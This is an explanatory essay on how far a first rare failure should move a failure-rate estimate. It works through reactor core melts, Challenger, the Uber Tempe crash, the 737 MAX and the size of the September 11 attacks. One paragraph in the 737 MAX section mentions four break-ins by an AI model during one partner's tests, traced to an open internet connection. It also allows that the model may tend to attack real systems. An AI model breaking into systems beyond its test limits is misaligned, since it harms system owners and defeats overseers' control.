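Martz combined the same opinion directly with the 310 quiet reactor-years. An arithmetic error in his first letter nearly doubled the exposure and made his mean look slightly lower than theirs. His later *Corrigendum* gives the correct distribution, with a shape of 2 and an exposure of 6,977. Its most probable rate is 14 melts per 100,000 reactor-years, and its mean is 29, with a 95% chance that the rate is below 68.

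Apostolakis and Mosleh conceded in their *Reply to "Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency"* (1980) that their prior had given very small rates more weight than their knowledge justified. They added that the other figures had changed much less than the most probable rate. That is a fair defense for forecasting, because the mean determines the forecast, and the two means differ by a factor of only 1.7 even though the most probable rates differ by a factor of eight.

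Heising had a different worry about treating opinions as data. Suppose one expert says a quantity is a whole number from 1 to 4, and another says it is from 4 to 7. If a forecaster treats both as reliable, independent evidence, Bayes' rule makes her certain that it is 4. If she suspects that one of them is wrong, she should average their distributions, which keeps the range from 1 to 7 open. Heising thought this problem applied to core melts because the critics had made their estimates by multiplying the figure in WASH-1400, so their estimates were not independent of it.

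### How far one melt should have moved the estimate

The table applies the first-event multiplier, 1 + 1/a, where a is the distribution's shape parameter, to the distributions from the dispute and to one that Martz fitted to the unadjusted WASH-1400 results. The calculation counts Three Mile Island as one full melt and leaves out the few hundred reactor-years without a melt. Estimates are in melts per 100,000 reactor-years.

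| Beliefs before the accident | Shape | Before | After one melt | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apostolakis and Mosleh, operating experience only | 0.12 | 100 | 933 | 9.3 |
| WASH-1400, unadjusted | 0.80 | 8 | 18 | 2.25 |
| Apostolakis and Mosleh, with expert opinion | 1.12 | 17 | 31 | 1.9 |
| Martz, with expert opinion | 2 | 29 | 43 | 1.5 |

The ninefold update applies only to a forecaster who ignores WASH-1400 altogether, and it is too large even for her. It leaves her expecting a melt every 107 reactor-years, although reactors had already run for at least 310 reactor-years with one melt. The update is too large because Apostolakis and Mosleh's distribution represented those 310 reactor-years as only 120.

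After the accident, a forecaster who accepted the study's stated uncertainty should have roughly doubled her estimate, and one who started from Martz's estimate should have raised hers by half. Updating on the accident would also have slightly reduced the ratio between Martz's estimate and Apostolakis and Mosleh's combined estimate, leaving them at 43 and 31.

Someone who doubles a very low estimate may appear not to have reacted at all. Leuthäusser (2011), in *Bayes and GAUs*, used a similar model with a shape of 1 to explain why supporters and opponents of nuclear power react so differently to accidents. His model has one free number, the average number of accident-free reactor-years that a person expects in advance. Suppose 442 reactors have each run for 40 years. Someone who expected 25,000 reactor-years per accident would put the chance of a major accident in the next 20 years at 17%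 if none had happened and 31% if one had. For someone who expected a million, the figures are 0.9% and 1.7%. An accident roughly doubles both estimates, but it gives only the first person much reason to change her mind about nuclear power.

Apostolakis and Mosleh themselves rejected this kind of calculation for Three Mile Island. They wrote that treating the accident as "just another statistical point" would be wrong, and that they would ask the experts again what they believed. In 1980 they challenged Martz and Easterling to say how they would turn the accident into an objective likelihood.

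An accident is a good reason to ask the experts again. *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, attributes the accident to a combination of equipment failure and operators who couldn't tell what state the reactor was in. If WASH-1400 underestimated such confusion, it also gave many other accident paths too low a probability, and counting core melts wouldn't reveal this. But experts questioned after an accident have already allowed for it, so a forecaster who uses their new opinions would count the accident twice if she also added it to her data. The new opinions could also outweigh everything else under the weighting that Apostolakis and Mosleh used.

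### A whole melt, part of one, or none

WASH-1400 described a core melt as a process that would eventually breach the containment building, typically when the molten mass ate through the concrete floor. At Three Mile Island, some of the fuel and its metal cladding melted, a small amount of radioactive material escaped, and nobody was injured. The accident was too serious to count as zero core melts, but it stopped well short of what the study meant by one. The study's prediction that most melts would do little harm to the public looked sound, but the accident was evidence for that prediction only if it counted as a melt.

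Whether Three Mile Island counts as a melt can reverse the direction of the update. Suppose a forecaster thinks WASH-1400, which gives a mean of 9 melts per 100,000 reactor-years, and its critics, who say 90, are equally likely to be right. US reactors had run for about 620 reactor-years by 1979, according to a figure that Heising used. The chance of at least one melt in that time is about 5% if the study is right and 43% if the critics are. Her probability that the critics are right rises from 50% to 89% if Three Mile Island was a melt, and falls to 38% if it wasn't, because she has then seen 620 reactor-years without one.

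Counting the accident as a fraction f of a melt gives a result in between, with a multiplier of 1 + f/a. If it counts as half a melt, Martz's estimate rises by 25%, while the estimate from the diffuse prior still grows fivefold.

In a study for the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center, Heising tried counting Three Mile Island as three different fractions of a melt, depending on the point of view. Her prior covered ten possible melt rates and gave WASH-1400 as much weight as all its critics combined. She then updated it on 620 reactor-years that included Three Mile Island and the Browns Ferry fire, which she counted as 0.03 of a melt. The figures below are calculated from her tables and are again in melts per 100,000 reactor-years.

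| Three Mile Island counted as | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 72 | 15 |
| 0.03 of a melt ("industry") | 27 | 8 |
| 0.10 of a melt ("reasonable") | 31 | 8 |
| 0.75 of a melt ("critics") | 95 | 60 |

Under the two lower values, the mean estimate fell by more than half after the worst accident in the history of US nuclear power. Heising's prior gave a 12% probability to rates so high that 620 reactor-years should have produced two or three melts, and a count of less than a quarter of a melt was strong evidence against those rates. She preferred the lower values and thought the accident was not a near miss, but she said she had chosen all three values mainly as examples. The median is more than seven times higher under the critics' value than under the industry's, so her calculation mostly shows how much the estimate depends on the fraction.

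The physicist Harold Lewis, who had led the outside review of WASH-1400, counted the accident as zero core melts rather than a fraction of one. In *Bayesian Estimation of Core-Melt Probability*, Lewis (1984) used an approximation of the WASH-1400 results as his prior and updated on "no core melt yet". His mean estimate fell by a factor of 2 to 4. He said he meant to illustrate the procedure, not to argue for the decrease. A decrease that large requires a prior with a long tail of high core-melt rates, because a fairly short record without a melt is only weak evidence against low rates.

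Lewis (1984), in *Precursors in Bayesian Estimation of Core-Melt Probability*, then added near misses, which engineers call precursors. He split the probability of a melt into the probability of a precursor and the probability that the remaining safety systems then fail. Each precursor raises the first probability, and each one that stops short of a melt lowers the second. The total again fell by a factor of 2 to 4. This is more informative than using a fixed fraction, because a long run of harmless near misses can show that the fraction was too high.

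*Core-Melt Probability Update* (Lewis, 1988) made the definition explicit. A melt meant "core on the floor", and only US reactors counted, so neither Three Mile Island nor the 1986 Chernobyl disaster in Soviet Ukraine qualified. Lewis's estimate kept falling as melt-free experience accumulated, and each lower estimate implied that a further melt-free period was more probable.

Researchers working for the NRC had meanwhile done the opposite and defined the event as severe core damage, which had undoubtedly happened at Three Mile Island. According to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the outside review had recommended in 1978 that the NRC analyze precursors as they occurred, and the NRC started a program to do so in the summer of 1979. Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, screened about 19,400 reports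 plants had filed from 1969 to 1979. They found 169 precursors and estimated the chance that each would have led to severe core damage. Adding these chances up gave between 170 and 450 cases of severe core damage per 100,000 reactor-years, at least 34 times the WASH-1400 median for melts.

About half of that total came from Three Mile Island. In the preface, William Cottrell, who directed the center that did the work, asked who could say whether such an accident had been due once every 4 years or once every 100. He thought the estimate could be too low by a factor of 2 or 3, or too high by a factor of 10 or 100. According to a later NRC account, the report was controversial because its estimate was so high. Within two years, Lewis's estimate and the NRC program's had moved in opposite directions, largely because only the NRC program's definition of the event included Three Mile Island.

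### How far Fukushima moved the estimate

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to melts in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, counted the three melts as one accident and included partial melts, with or without a release of radioactive material. By that definition, Fukushima was the tenth core-melt accident in about 14,500 reactor-years, and Three Mile Island was the sixth. They ran the update with four models, again expressing rates in melts per 100,000 reactor-years.

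| Model | Before Fukushima | After | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, from the record alone | 62 | 67 | 1.08 |
| Constant rate, with a prior from a 1990 engineering study | 41 | 44 | 1.08 |
| Rate that falls steadily over time | 1.0 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Rate in which older years count for less | 4.4 | 195 | 44 |

The first two results match the multiplier's prediction for a tenth event. Going from nine events to ten raises the count by 11%, and the extra reactor-years make the increase in the estimated rate slightly smaller. But half of the ten accidents happened before 1970, when few reactors existed, so the third model fits a rate that fell by about 11% a year. By 2010 that rate was so low that a new melt was a considerable surprise, and the melt more than tripled the estimate.

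In the fourth model, the weight of all earlier experience shrinks by 19% every year. The last melt before Fukushima was at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989, and by 2010 it retained less than 2% of its original weight. Fukushima was therefore almost a first occurrence in this model, and the estimate jumped. The paper's abstract gives a tenfold increase, but the results in the table show a factor of 44.

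Escobar Rangel and Lévêque favor the fourth model. A statistical test rejected the assumption that every year's evidence deserves equal weight, which they attribute to safety improvements spreading slowly through a fleet of long-lived reactors. They also thought the accident's causes made a large increase realistic. Since the 1980s there had been evidence that waves higher than 10 meters had struck the area, and both the plant's operator and the Japanese regulator had ignored it. Other plants might have similar hazards and similarly weak regulators. Apostolakis and Mosleh could have made a similar argument about Three Mile Island, where the causes were also more informative than the count. Even so, 195 per 100,000 is hard to believe as a forecast, because with 433 reactors in operation it implies about 0.85 melts worldwide in the following year.

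### The later record

Reactors around the world have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the World Today*, an industry source. That is about 5,500 more than Escobar Rangel and Lévêque had data for, and no core melt has occurred in that time. If the rate had stayed at their constant 67 per 100,000 reactor-years, the chance of no melt would have been about 2.5%. Under the steadily falling rate, which gives 3.2 per 100,000, it would have been 84%. The years since Fukushima therefore favor a falling rate over a constant one, and show that the small 8% update started from an estimate that was already too high.

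Four core-melt accidents on the same definition have occurred since Three Mile Island, counting Fukushima once: Saint-Laurent in France in 1980, Chernobyl, Greifswald and Fukushima. That is a little over 20 per 100,000 reactor-years. The WASH-1400 median of 5 was too low for this group of reactors. The estimates of 17 and 29, which included the critics' views but not the accident, were much closer. After Fukushima, Rose and Sweeting analyzed past core melts and estimated a rate of one per 3,704 reactor-years, or 27 per 100,000.

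But WASH-1400 covered only the water-cooled designs then in use in the United States, and two of the four later accidents happened in reactors of other kinds. Leaving those two out roughly halves the number of accidents per reactor-year and brings it near the study's mean of 9, so the study looks much better when judged on the designs it covered. US reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1979 without a second melt. The chance of such a record was 26% under Martz's distribution after updating on one melt, 37% under the combined distribution from Apostolakis and Mosleh, and 2% under the diffuse prior after its ninefold jump.

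This comparison makes the small updates look better than they were if the accident itself led to safer reactors. Minarick and Kukielka expected changes in procedures and equipment after 1979 to reduce the risk considerably, and a follow-up volume of *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents* found a lower average rate of severe core damage for 1980 and 1981. WASH-1400 had also predicted that newer plants would be safer. Rose and Sweeting, however, found little or no sign that the industry had learned from past accidents. A long period without another accident could mean that the estimate was always too high, or that it was right until engineers fixed the fault.

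Engineers and statisticians still disagree widely about the rate of major nuclear accidents. In *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, Bizet and Lévêque (2016) contrast a rate of about 10 per 100,000 reactor-years, based on past events, with a rate of 0.1, based on engineering studies. For 400 reactors, the first rate implies one major accident every 25 years, and the second implies one every 2,500 years.

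## Challenger, the Tempe crash and the 737 MAX: first estimates checked against later records

If the first failure comes on the nth trial, the simplest estimate of the failure rate is the rate so far, one in n. This requires no engineering model or expert. Three other first failures have later records that help show how good this estimate is: the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the first death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car in 2018, and the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX later that year.

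### Challenger: from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 25

On January 28, 1986, on the Shuttle program's 25th flight, a seal in one of Challenger's two solid-fuel booster rockets failed during launch, and all seven crew members died. The physicist Richard Feynman collected the risk estimates that people at NASA had been using in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident. Working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

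Estimates of failure for the main engines alone varied just as widely. NASA's management gave 1 in 100,000, engineers at the manufacturer 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall center 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100.

The range safety officer, whose job was to protect the public from stray rockets, had instead used a reference class of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets. Of these, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. Since each Shuttle used two boosters, even a failure rate of 1 in 100 per booster meant about 1 in 50 per flight. NASA officials rejected the comparison because the earlier rockets had carried no crew.

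By coincidence, the Shuttle's own record after Challenger was also one loss in 25 flights. How much this should have changed someone's estimate depended on whether she had believed the managers or the engineers. A loss on the 25th flight, after 24 successes, was nearly 800 times more probable under the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 than under the managers' 1 in 100,000. Someone who had been 99% sure the managers were right, and had given the engineers the other 1%, should have lowered her confidence in the managers to 11%. Someone who already agreed with the engineers, about as firmly as if she had seen one loss in 100 flights, should have updated much less. In the gamma-Poisson model, her estimate would have risen from 1% to two losses in 125 flights, or 1.6%.

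NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, Challenger and then Columbia, on the 113th flight in February 2003. That is a rate of 1 in 68. If the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 had been right, the chance of at least two losses would have been 39%, so their estimate fits the record well. The estimate of 1 in 25 fits less well, because it implied 4.4 losses in the 110 flights after Challenger and there was one. If that estimate had been right, the chance of one loss or none would have been about 6%.

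### Why "one in n so far" runs high

Part of this overestimate comes from stopping the count at the first failure. If each flight has a chance p of failing, the first failure comes on flight n with probability p(1 − p)^(n−1). A forecaster who then announces 1/n will, averaged over all the possible histories, announce

p × [1 + (1 − p)/2 + (1 − p)²/3 + …] = p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

With a true rate of 1%, this average is 4.65%, nearly five times too high. The error grows as the event gets rarer.

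| True chance per trial | Average of "one in n" | Times too high | Median of "one in n" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.6% | 2.6 | 14% |
| 1% | 4.65% | 4.7 | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.69% | 6.9 | 0.14% |
| 0.01% | 0.092% | 9.2 | 0.014% |

The median estimate is much closer to the truth than the average. At a true rate of 1%, the first failure has an even chance of coming by flight 69, and a forecaster who then estimates 1 in 69 is not far wrong. Early failures raise the average. About one history in ten has a failure within the first ten flights, which produces an estimate of 10% or more, and those histories account for over half of the 4.65% average. Very late failures can't offset them, because the estimate can't fall below zero.

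Early failures tend to make headlines, so a forecaster following many new technologies will hear most about the ones that failed soonest. A "one in n" estimate will exaggerate the failure rates of those technologies most.

When the count stops at the first failure, no useful formula removes the bias from the estimated failure rate. The only estimate that is right on average is 100% if the first trial fails and 0% otherwise. If the count runs to the second failure, the unbiased estimate is one divided by the number of trials before it. For the Shuttle, that gives 1 in 112, assuming the risk stayed constant. A count that stops at a date chosen in advance does not have this bias.

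A forecaster who uses Bayes' rule needs no separate correction for the stopping point, since the probability of 24 successes followed by a loss is the same whether or not she meant to stop there. In the example above, her prior pulled the estimate from 4% down to 1.6% because it counted as 100 imaginary flights, against 25 real ones. The answer therefore depends on the prior. If her prior had a shape of 1 and used the managers' rate, her estimate would have risen from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 50,000.

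### Shuttle risk after repairs

The Shuttle's risk also changed during the program. NASA later recalculated the risk of earlier flights using its most complete risk model, which incorporated 30 years of experience. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, relays the results from Florida Today. The chance of disaster was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, and 1 in 90 by 2011. A later paper that draws on the same work gives 1 in 12 for the first flight.

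If that reconstruction is right, the raw 1 in 25 was too low for the flights already flown and for the first flights after Challenger, and became too high only later in the program. By the reconstruction's figures, NASA should have expected to lose two or three Shuttles in the first 25 flights, and had about a 25% chance of losing no more than one. One loss in 25 flights is therefore consistent with the reconstruction but doesn't confirm its high early figures, which come from a model that engineers built after both accidents.

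*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the Shuttle's risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights, because nobody was addressing the faults that contributed most to it. The risk fell in steps, mostly after the two accidents had exposed those faults. A forecaster was right to lower her estimate after 24 successful flights, but the flights themselves were not making the Shuttle safer.

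*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) estimates how much successive changes to the Shuttle altered its risk. The redesign after Challenger cut the total risk by about 40%, which would take it from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 17. A new way of applying insulating foam to the fuel tank then raised the risk by about 80%, because more debris came off and hit the Shuttle. A risk assessment from 1998, the year of the first flight affected, put the chance of a loss at 1 in 234. Debris of this kind later destroyed Columbia, and the changes made after that accident cut the risk by about 35%. Anyone who lowers an estimate because of repairs should therefore allow for new faults, including ones the repairs introduce.

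Applying the 40% reduction to the 1.6% estimate gives just under 1%, close to the later record of one loss in 110 flights, or about 0.9%. Nobody could have expected the two to agree so closely, and in 1986 the 40% would have been a guess.

Uncrewed rockets improved more smoothly. Benjamin and colleagues found that the chance of a loss typically halved over roughly the first 40 flights for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family and the American Atlas and Delta. Those rockets failed often, and each failure gave engineers something to fix, so reliability improved in many small steps that together look like a smooth curve. Delta also started with few hidden faults because its designers had replaced the parts that proved unreliable in its predecessor, Thor, which failed on five of its first ten launches.

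Feynman had made a similar allowance for repairs in his own estimate for the Shuttle's main engines. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, equivalent to 500 missions for a single engine, or a rate of 1 in 31 per engine per mission. But 13 of the failures came in the first half of that time and only three in the second, and engineers had probably solved many of the problems. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one surprise, which gives 1 in 500, not counting known problems that remained unsolved. This second estimate is 16 times lower than the first and depends on a judgment about which repairs had worked.

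The near misses before Challenger make it hard to accept the 2011 claim by John Shannon, the Shuttle program manager, that "there was no way to know at the time" how high the early risk was. *Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012) lists gas-sealing problems in the boosters on 14 of the 24 flights before Challenger. Applied to 14 problems that caused no disaster, Laplace's rule gives the next problem a 1 in 16 chance of causing a disaster. Since 58% of flights had a problem, that implies a risk of 3.6% per flight. This is close to the raw figure after the accident, but it could have been calculated beforehand. Laplace's rule usually overestimates the risk of unprecedented events, so the true risk could have been several times lower, but that would still be hundreds of times higher than the managers' estimate.

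NASA officials drew the opposite conclusion from the same flights. Hot gas had worn into one seal to a depth of a third of its radius, and tests suggested that a seal would fail only when cut three times as deep, so the officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seals to wear at all. The wear varied between flights for reasons nobody understood, so it could be worse the next time. In terms of the gamma-Poisson model, the officials counted 14 near misses as 14 successes. Those flights supported only a somewhat lower estimate of the chance that a near miss would turn into a loss.

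### Tempe: one death and an uncertain denominator

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car fitted with the company's own automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the automated system was active, and a human operator had been at the wheel for about 19 minutes.

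The obvious starting estimate was the record of human drivers. The United States has roughly one road death per 90 million miles driven, and roughly one pedestrian death per 500 million. Assuming Uber's cars had driven a round 3 million miles in automated tests before the crash, "one in n so far" gives one death per 3 million miles, over 150 times the human rate for pedestrians. If the true distance was different, rates based on it change in inverse proportion.

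The uncertainty in that figure is easy to calculate. If the number of deaths follows a Poisson distribution, the exact 95% interval for one observed event runs from 0.025 to 5.57 expected events. At 0.025 expected events, the chance of seeing one or more is only 2.5%:

1 − e^(−0.0253) = 0.025

At 5.57, the chance of seeing one or none is only 2.5%:

e^(−5.57) × (1 + 5.57) = 0.025

With one event, the upper limit is 220 times the lower one. After ten events, the limits would be 4.8 and 18.4, less than a factor of four apart. For Uber, the interval runs from one death per 119 million miles to one per 540,000. This interval assumes a distance fixed in advance. If the count instead stops at the death, the upper limit falls from 5.57 to 3.69 expected events, or one death per 810,000 miles, and the lower limit stays the same.

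Whether Uber's cars were clearly worse than human drivers depends on which deaths we count. The human rate of one pedestrian death per 500 million miles is outside the interval, and at that rate the chance of a death within 3 million miles was 0.6%. But people would also have treated the death of a passenger or another driver as a first occurrence. The human rate for all road deaths, one per 90 million miles, is just inside the interval and gives a chance of about 3%. A forecaster who had said beforehand that she was watching for any death should use the second comparison. Both comparisons are rough because the test cars drove on different roads from the average American.

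The estimate also depends on the choice of reference class. Dividing by Uber's miles because Uber had the crash can exaggerate the rate even if every company is equally safe. Suppose ten companies had each driven 3 million miles. One death in 30 million miles would appear as one in 3 million for whichever company had it. But dividing by all the companies' miles would hide a company that really was worse.

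The investigation gave good reasons to single out Uber. The safety board found that an "inadequate safety culture" at Uber's self-driving division had contributed to the crash, Automotive Fleet reported. Streetsblog USA reported that the team running the Arizona tests had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety staff, and that Uber had cut its test drivers from two per car to one five months before the crash. These findings would have been evidence of high risk at Uber even if nobody had died, but they are much weaker evidence about companies that still used two drivers. Uber later went back to two, so the rate from its first 3 million miles was a doubtful guide even to its own later testing.

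Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has since driven well over 100 million miles with no human at the wheel. At Uber's rate of one death per 3 million miles, Waymo's cars would have killed about 33 pedestrians in 100 million miles. If they killed none over that distance, a forecaster who had applied Uber's rate to the whole industry would have been badly wrong. In that case, if both companies' cars had the same death rate, there was only a 2.9% chance that the single death in their combined 103 million miles would fall within Uber's 3 million.

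Yet a Waymo record like that would be compatible with the low end of Uber's interval. At one death per 119 million miles, the chance of none in 100 million is 43%. The record also wouldn't show whether Waymo's cars were safer for pedestrians than human drivers. A fleet ten times as deadly to pedestrians as human drivers would still have a 14% chance of killing none in 100 million miles. Less serious crashes are much more common, so they can settle such comparisons sooner.

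### The 737 MAX: a fault in every plane

Before the 737 MAX crashes, flying had an even better safety record than driving. *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), testimony from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, counted one passenger death in over 90 million US airline flights in ten years. At one fatal accident per 90 million flights, a new model would have about a 0.3% chance of a fatal accident in its first 300,000 flights. That accident rate is too low for airlines worldwide, but a crash early in a new airliner's life was surprising on any reasonable estimate.

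On October 29, 2018, a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea. A faulty sensor had wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and new flight-control software called MCAS responded by pushing the nose down. The sensor fault was specific to that plane. A Florida repair firm had refurbished the sensor and left it misaligned by 21 degrees, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. But Boeing had installed MCAS in every 737 MAX, and a bad sensor could set it off in any of them.

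On November 7, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to recover from such a dive. The order did not mention MCAS, FlightGlobal noted. On December 3, FAA engineers finished calculating what would happen if Boeing never changed the software. They assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 planes and that one crew in 100 would fail to react properly when MCAS went wrong. They estimated 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The FAA requires a safety order when this figure is above 0.02.

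The FAA nevertheless let the planes fly. On March 10, 2019, 19 weeks after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after MCAS again responded to bad sensor data. The two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the model three days after the second.

### What a shared cause adds

A forecaster who only counts crashes treats each one as a random event that occurs at some unknown rate. If she already has a long record for airliners, one more crash barely changes her estimate of that rate. The first 737 MAX crash warranted a much larger update, because it raised the probability that every plane of that model had the same fault.

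Suppose a forecaster thinks a new airliner has a 5% chance of a serious hidden fault before it enters service. The chance of a crash in any 18 months is 30% with the fault and 1% without it, so her forecast for the first 18 months is 2.45%. If a crash happens, the likelihood ratio is 30. The probability of a fault rises to 61%, and her forecast for the next 18 months rises to 18.8%, nearly eight times the first. This large jump is consistent with the update multiplier, because a possible shared fault spreads her beliefs about the crash rate widely. If investigators then find the fault, her forecast rises to 30%. If they instead find a cause confined to one plane, such as a bad repair, it falls most of the way to 1%.

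If the planes share a fault, one repair may also protect the whole fleet. Suppose that after the crash, but before anyone has found the cause, Boeing issues a change that the forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of removing any shared fault. The probability that such a fault remains falls from 61% to 6%, and her forecast falls to 2.8%, almost what it was before the crash. So the same crash can justify raising the forecast eightfold or hardly at all, depending on whether the forecast covers the period before or after the repair.

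Anthropic's four break-ins also had a shared cause, the open internet connection in one outside partner's tests. Closing it should lower the forecast for that partner's tests much more than the forecast for tests built elsewhere. If the model itself tends to attack real systems, closing the connection would help less, because every copy of the model shares that tendency. The rate of break-ins can also rise between repairs if models become more capable, as the next cases of AI hacking illustrate.

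### How the FAA used its estimate

The FAA was deciding whether to ground the plane for the months before a repair, while nearly all of the 15 projected crashes lay decades ahead, in a much larger fleet. The committee reports that the agency expected the repair by July 2019. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020) gives an earlier date, April 12, for the redesign to be complete and installed.

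The FAA's own figures imply a roughly 2% chance of another crash between early December and July. If each of the 4,800 planes flew for 30 years, the projection comes to one crash per 9,350 plane-years, and a fleet of a few hundred, growing at the pace of recent deliveries, would fly a little over 200 plane-years in that period. If the fleet flew half as much over its life, the chance would be about 5%. An FAA spokesman said such analyses tended to overstate risk, according to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*. Boeing said its own analysis agreed with the FAA's.

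The weak point was the assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail. On that assumption, about 15 crashes over the fleet's life implies about 1,540 occasions on which MCAS would act on bad data. The fleet flew about 110 plane-years between the two crashes, so the FAA's figures implied roughly one such occasion in that period, and there was at least one. The FAA may therefore have been about right on how often the problem would arise. But the probability of a second crash in those 19 weeks was only about 1.2% if 1% of crews would fail, compared with 45% if half would.

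The likelihood ratio is about 38. Someone who had been 90% confident in the FAA's figure of 1 in 100, and had given the other 10% to 1 in 2, should have been only 19% confident in the FAA's figure after the second crash. If they had also considered a third hypothesis, say 1 in 10, it would have taken some of the probability, but they should still have moved a long way from 1 in 100.

Boeing had evidence on this point before either crash. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing had not told the FAA. One slow response is too little to establish a failure rate, but it was 50 times more probable if half of crews would be too slow than if only 1 in 100 would. Engineers should therefore have tried several failure rates instead of one.

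The number may have been based on little evidence. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that for a different analysis he had asked several FAA pilots how often crews would respond wrongly to a failure. Their answers varied hugely, and he settled on 1 in 100. A National Academies panel later recommended that the FAA account for such uncertainty and measure how crews really perform. The panel could not examine the MAX analysis in detail because FAA management declined to discuss it.

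In February 2019, the FAA's safety chief, Ali Bahrami, described the Lion Air crash to two members of Congress as a "one off" and attributed it to poor pilot performance. His account was consistent with an estimate that 99 crews in 100 would cope, but not with the FAA's own conclusion three months earlier that the lasting solution was a design change. Poor performance by one crew was also no reason to expect the next to do better, unless the order to airlines had prepared them.

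Before the grounding, some FAA engineers suggested a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days if nothing changed, according to The Week's *FAA overruled engineers to let Boeing 737 Max keep flying, report alleges*. FAA officials set the estimate aside because managers had not reviewed it and it lacked detailed flight data. For the 387 planes then in service, the December projection implied about a 0.7% chance over 60 days. That projection assumed one crew failure in 100. Assuming one in two instead gives 29%, so changing that assumption alone is enough to reach the engineers' figure.

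Nobody can check the projection of 15 crashes, because regulators grounded the planes and Boeing rewrote the software. The 19 weeks between the crashes are the only test of the estimate under the conditions it assumed.

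## The September 11 attacks: what one event says about how bad later ones will be

A plane crash rarely kills many more people than were on board, so a forecaster who knows how often airliners crash can also roughly estimate how many people will die. Terrorist attacks have no obvious limit of this kind. Most deadly attacks kill a few people, but the September 11, 2001 attacks killed nearly 3,000. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) estimated the probability of an attack that deadly. They used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, in which September 11 was almost six times as deadly as the next-worst attack.

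The sizes of attacks have a heavy tail, which means that a few rare attacks account for a large share of all the deaths. In the database, 994 attacks killed at least 10 people. Within this group, the chance that an attack killed at least x people is close to

(x / 10)^−1.4

Statisticians call this a power law. The exponent, A, is 1.4 here, and a smaller A means a heavier tail. At 1.4, attacks that kill ten times as many people are 25 times as rare. The median attack in the group would kill 16 people and the average one 35, and the worst 1% of attacks would cause about 27% of the deaths. If sizes followed an exponential distribution with the same average, a given attack would have less than a 1 in 10^47 chance of being as deadly as September 11. Estimates for extreme attacks therefore depend heavily on the shape of the curve at sizes with hardly any data.

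### How probable an attack of this size was

The power law gives a quick estimate. Clauset and Woodard set the threshold at 2,749 deaths, the reported toll in New York. An attack that kills at least 10 people reaches that threshold with probability 274.9^−1.4, or about 1 in 2,600. Over 994 attacks, that comes to 0.38 expected cases, so the chance of at least one in the 40 years was

1 − e^(−0.38) = 32%

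This calculation treats the exponent as known exactly. To account for error, Clauset and Woodard removed September 11 from the data and drew random samples from the remaining attacks, with repeats allowed. They fitted a curve to the tail of each sample, calculated the chance of at least one attack above the threshold, and averaged the results over 10,000 samples. They also tried two other curves, the stretched exponential and the log-normal, which fall off faster at extreme sizes but fit the data about equally well.

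The table gives their estimates for 1968 to 2007, with 90% intervals, and their forecasts for 2012 to 2021. The forecasts depend on how many deadly attacks happen each year.

| Curve | 1968–2007 | 2012–2021, 400 attacks a year | 2,000 a year ("status quo") | 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, from 10 deaths up | 30% (20–41%) | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Power law, starting point fitted | 35% (18–67%) | – | – | – |
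| Stretched exponential | 19% (12–27%) | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 11% (6–17%) | 4% | 19% | 64% |

Clauset and Woodard put the historical probability at 11–35% and concluded that September 11 was not a statistical outlier. Their estimate rose to 53%, with an interval from 12% to 85%, when they used a second database with a broader definition of terrorism, and to 56% when they fitted a separate curve to each type of weapon.

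Clauset and Woodard also used data on attacks before 1998, which were mainly international, to estimate a 48% chance of at least one international attack on this scale over the 40 years. They did the calculation a decade after the September 11 attacks, but a forecaster could in principle have seen the danger in the data beforehand.

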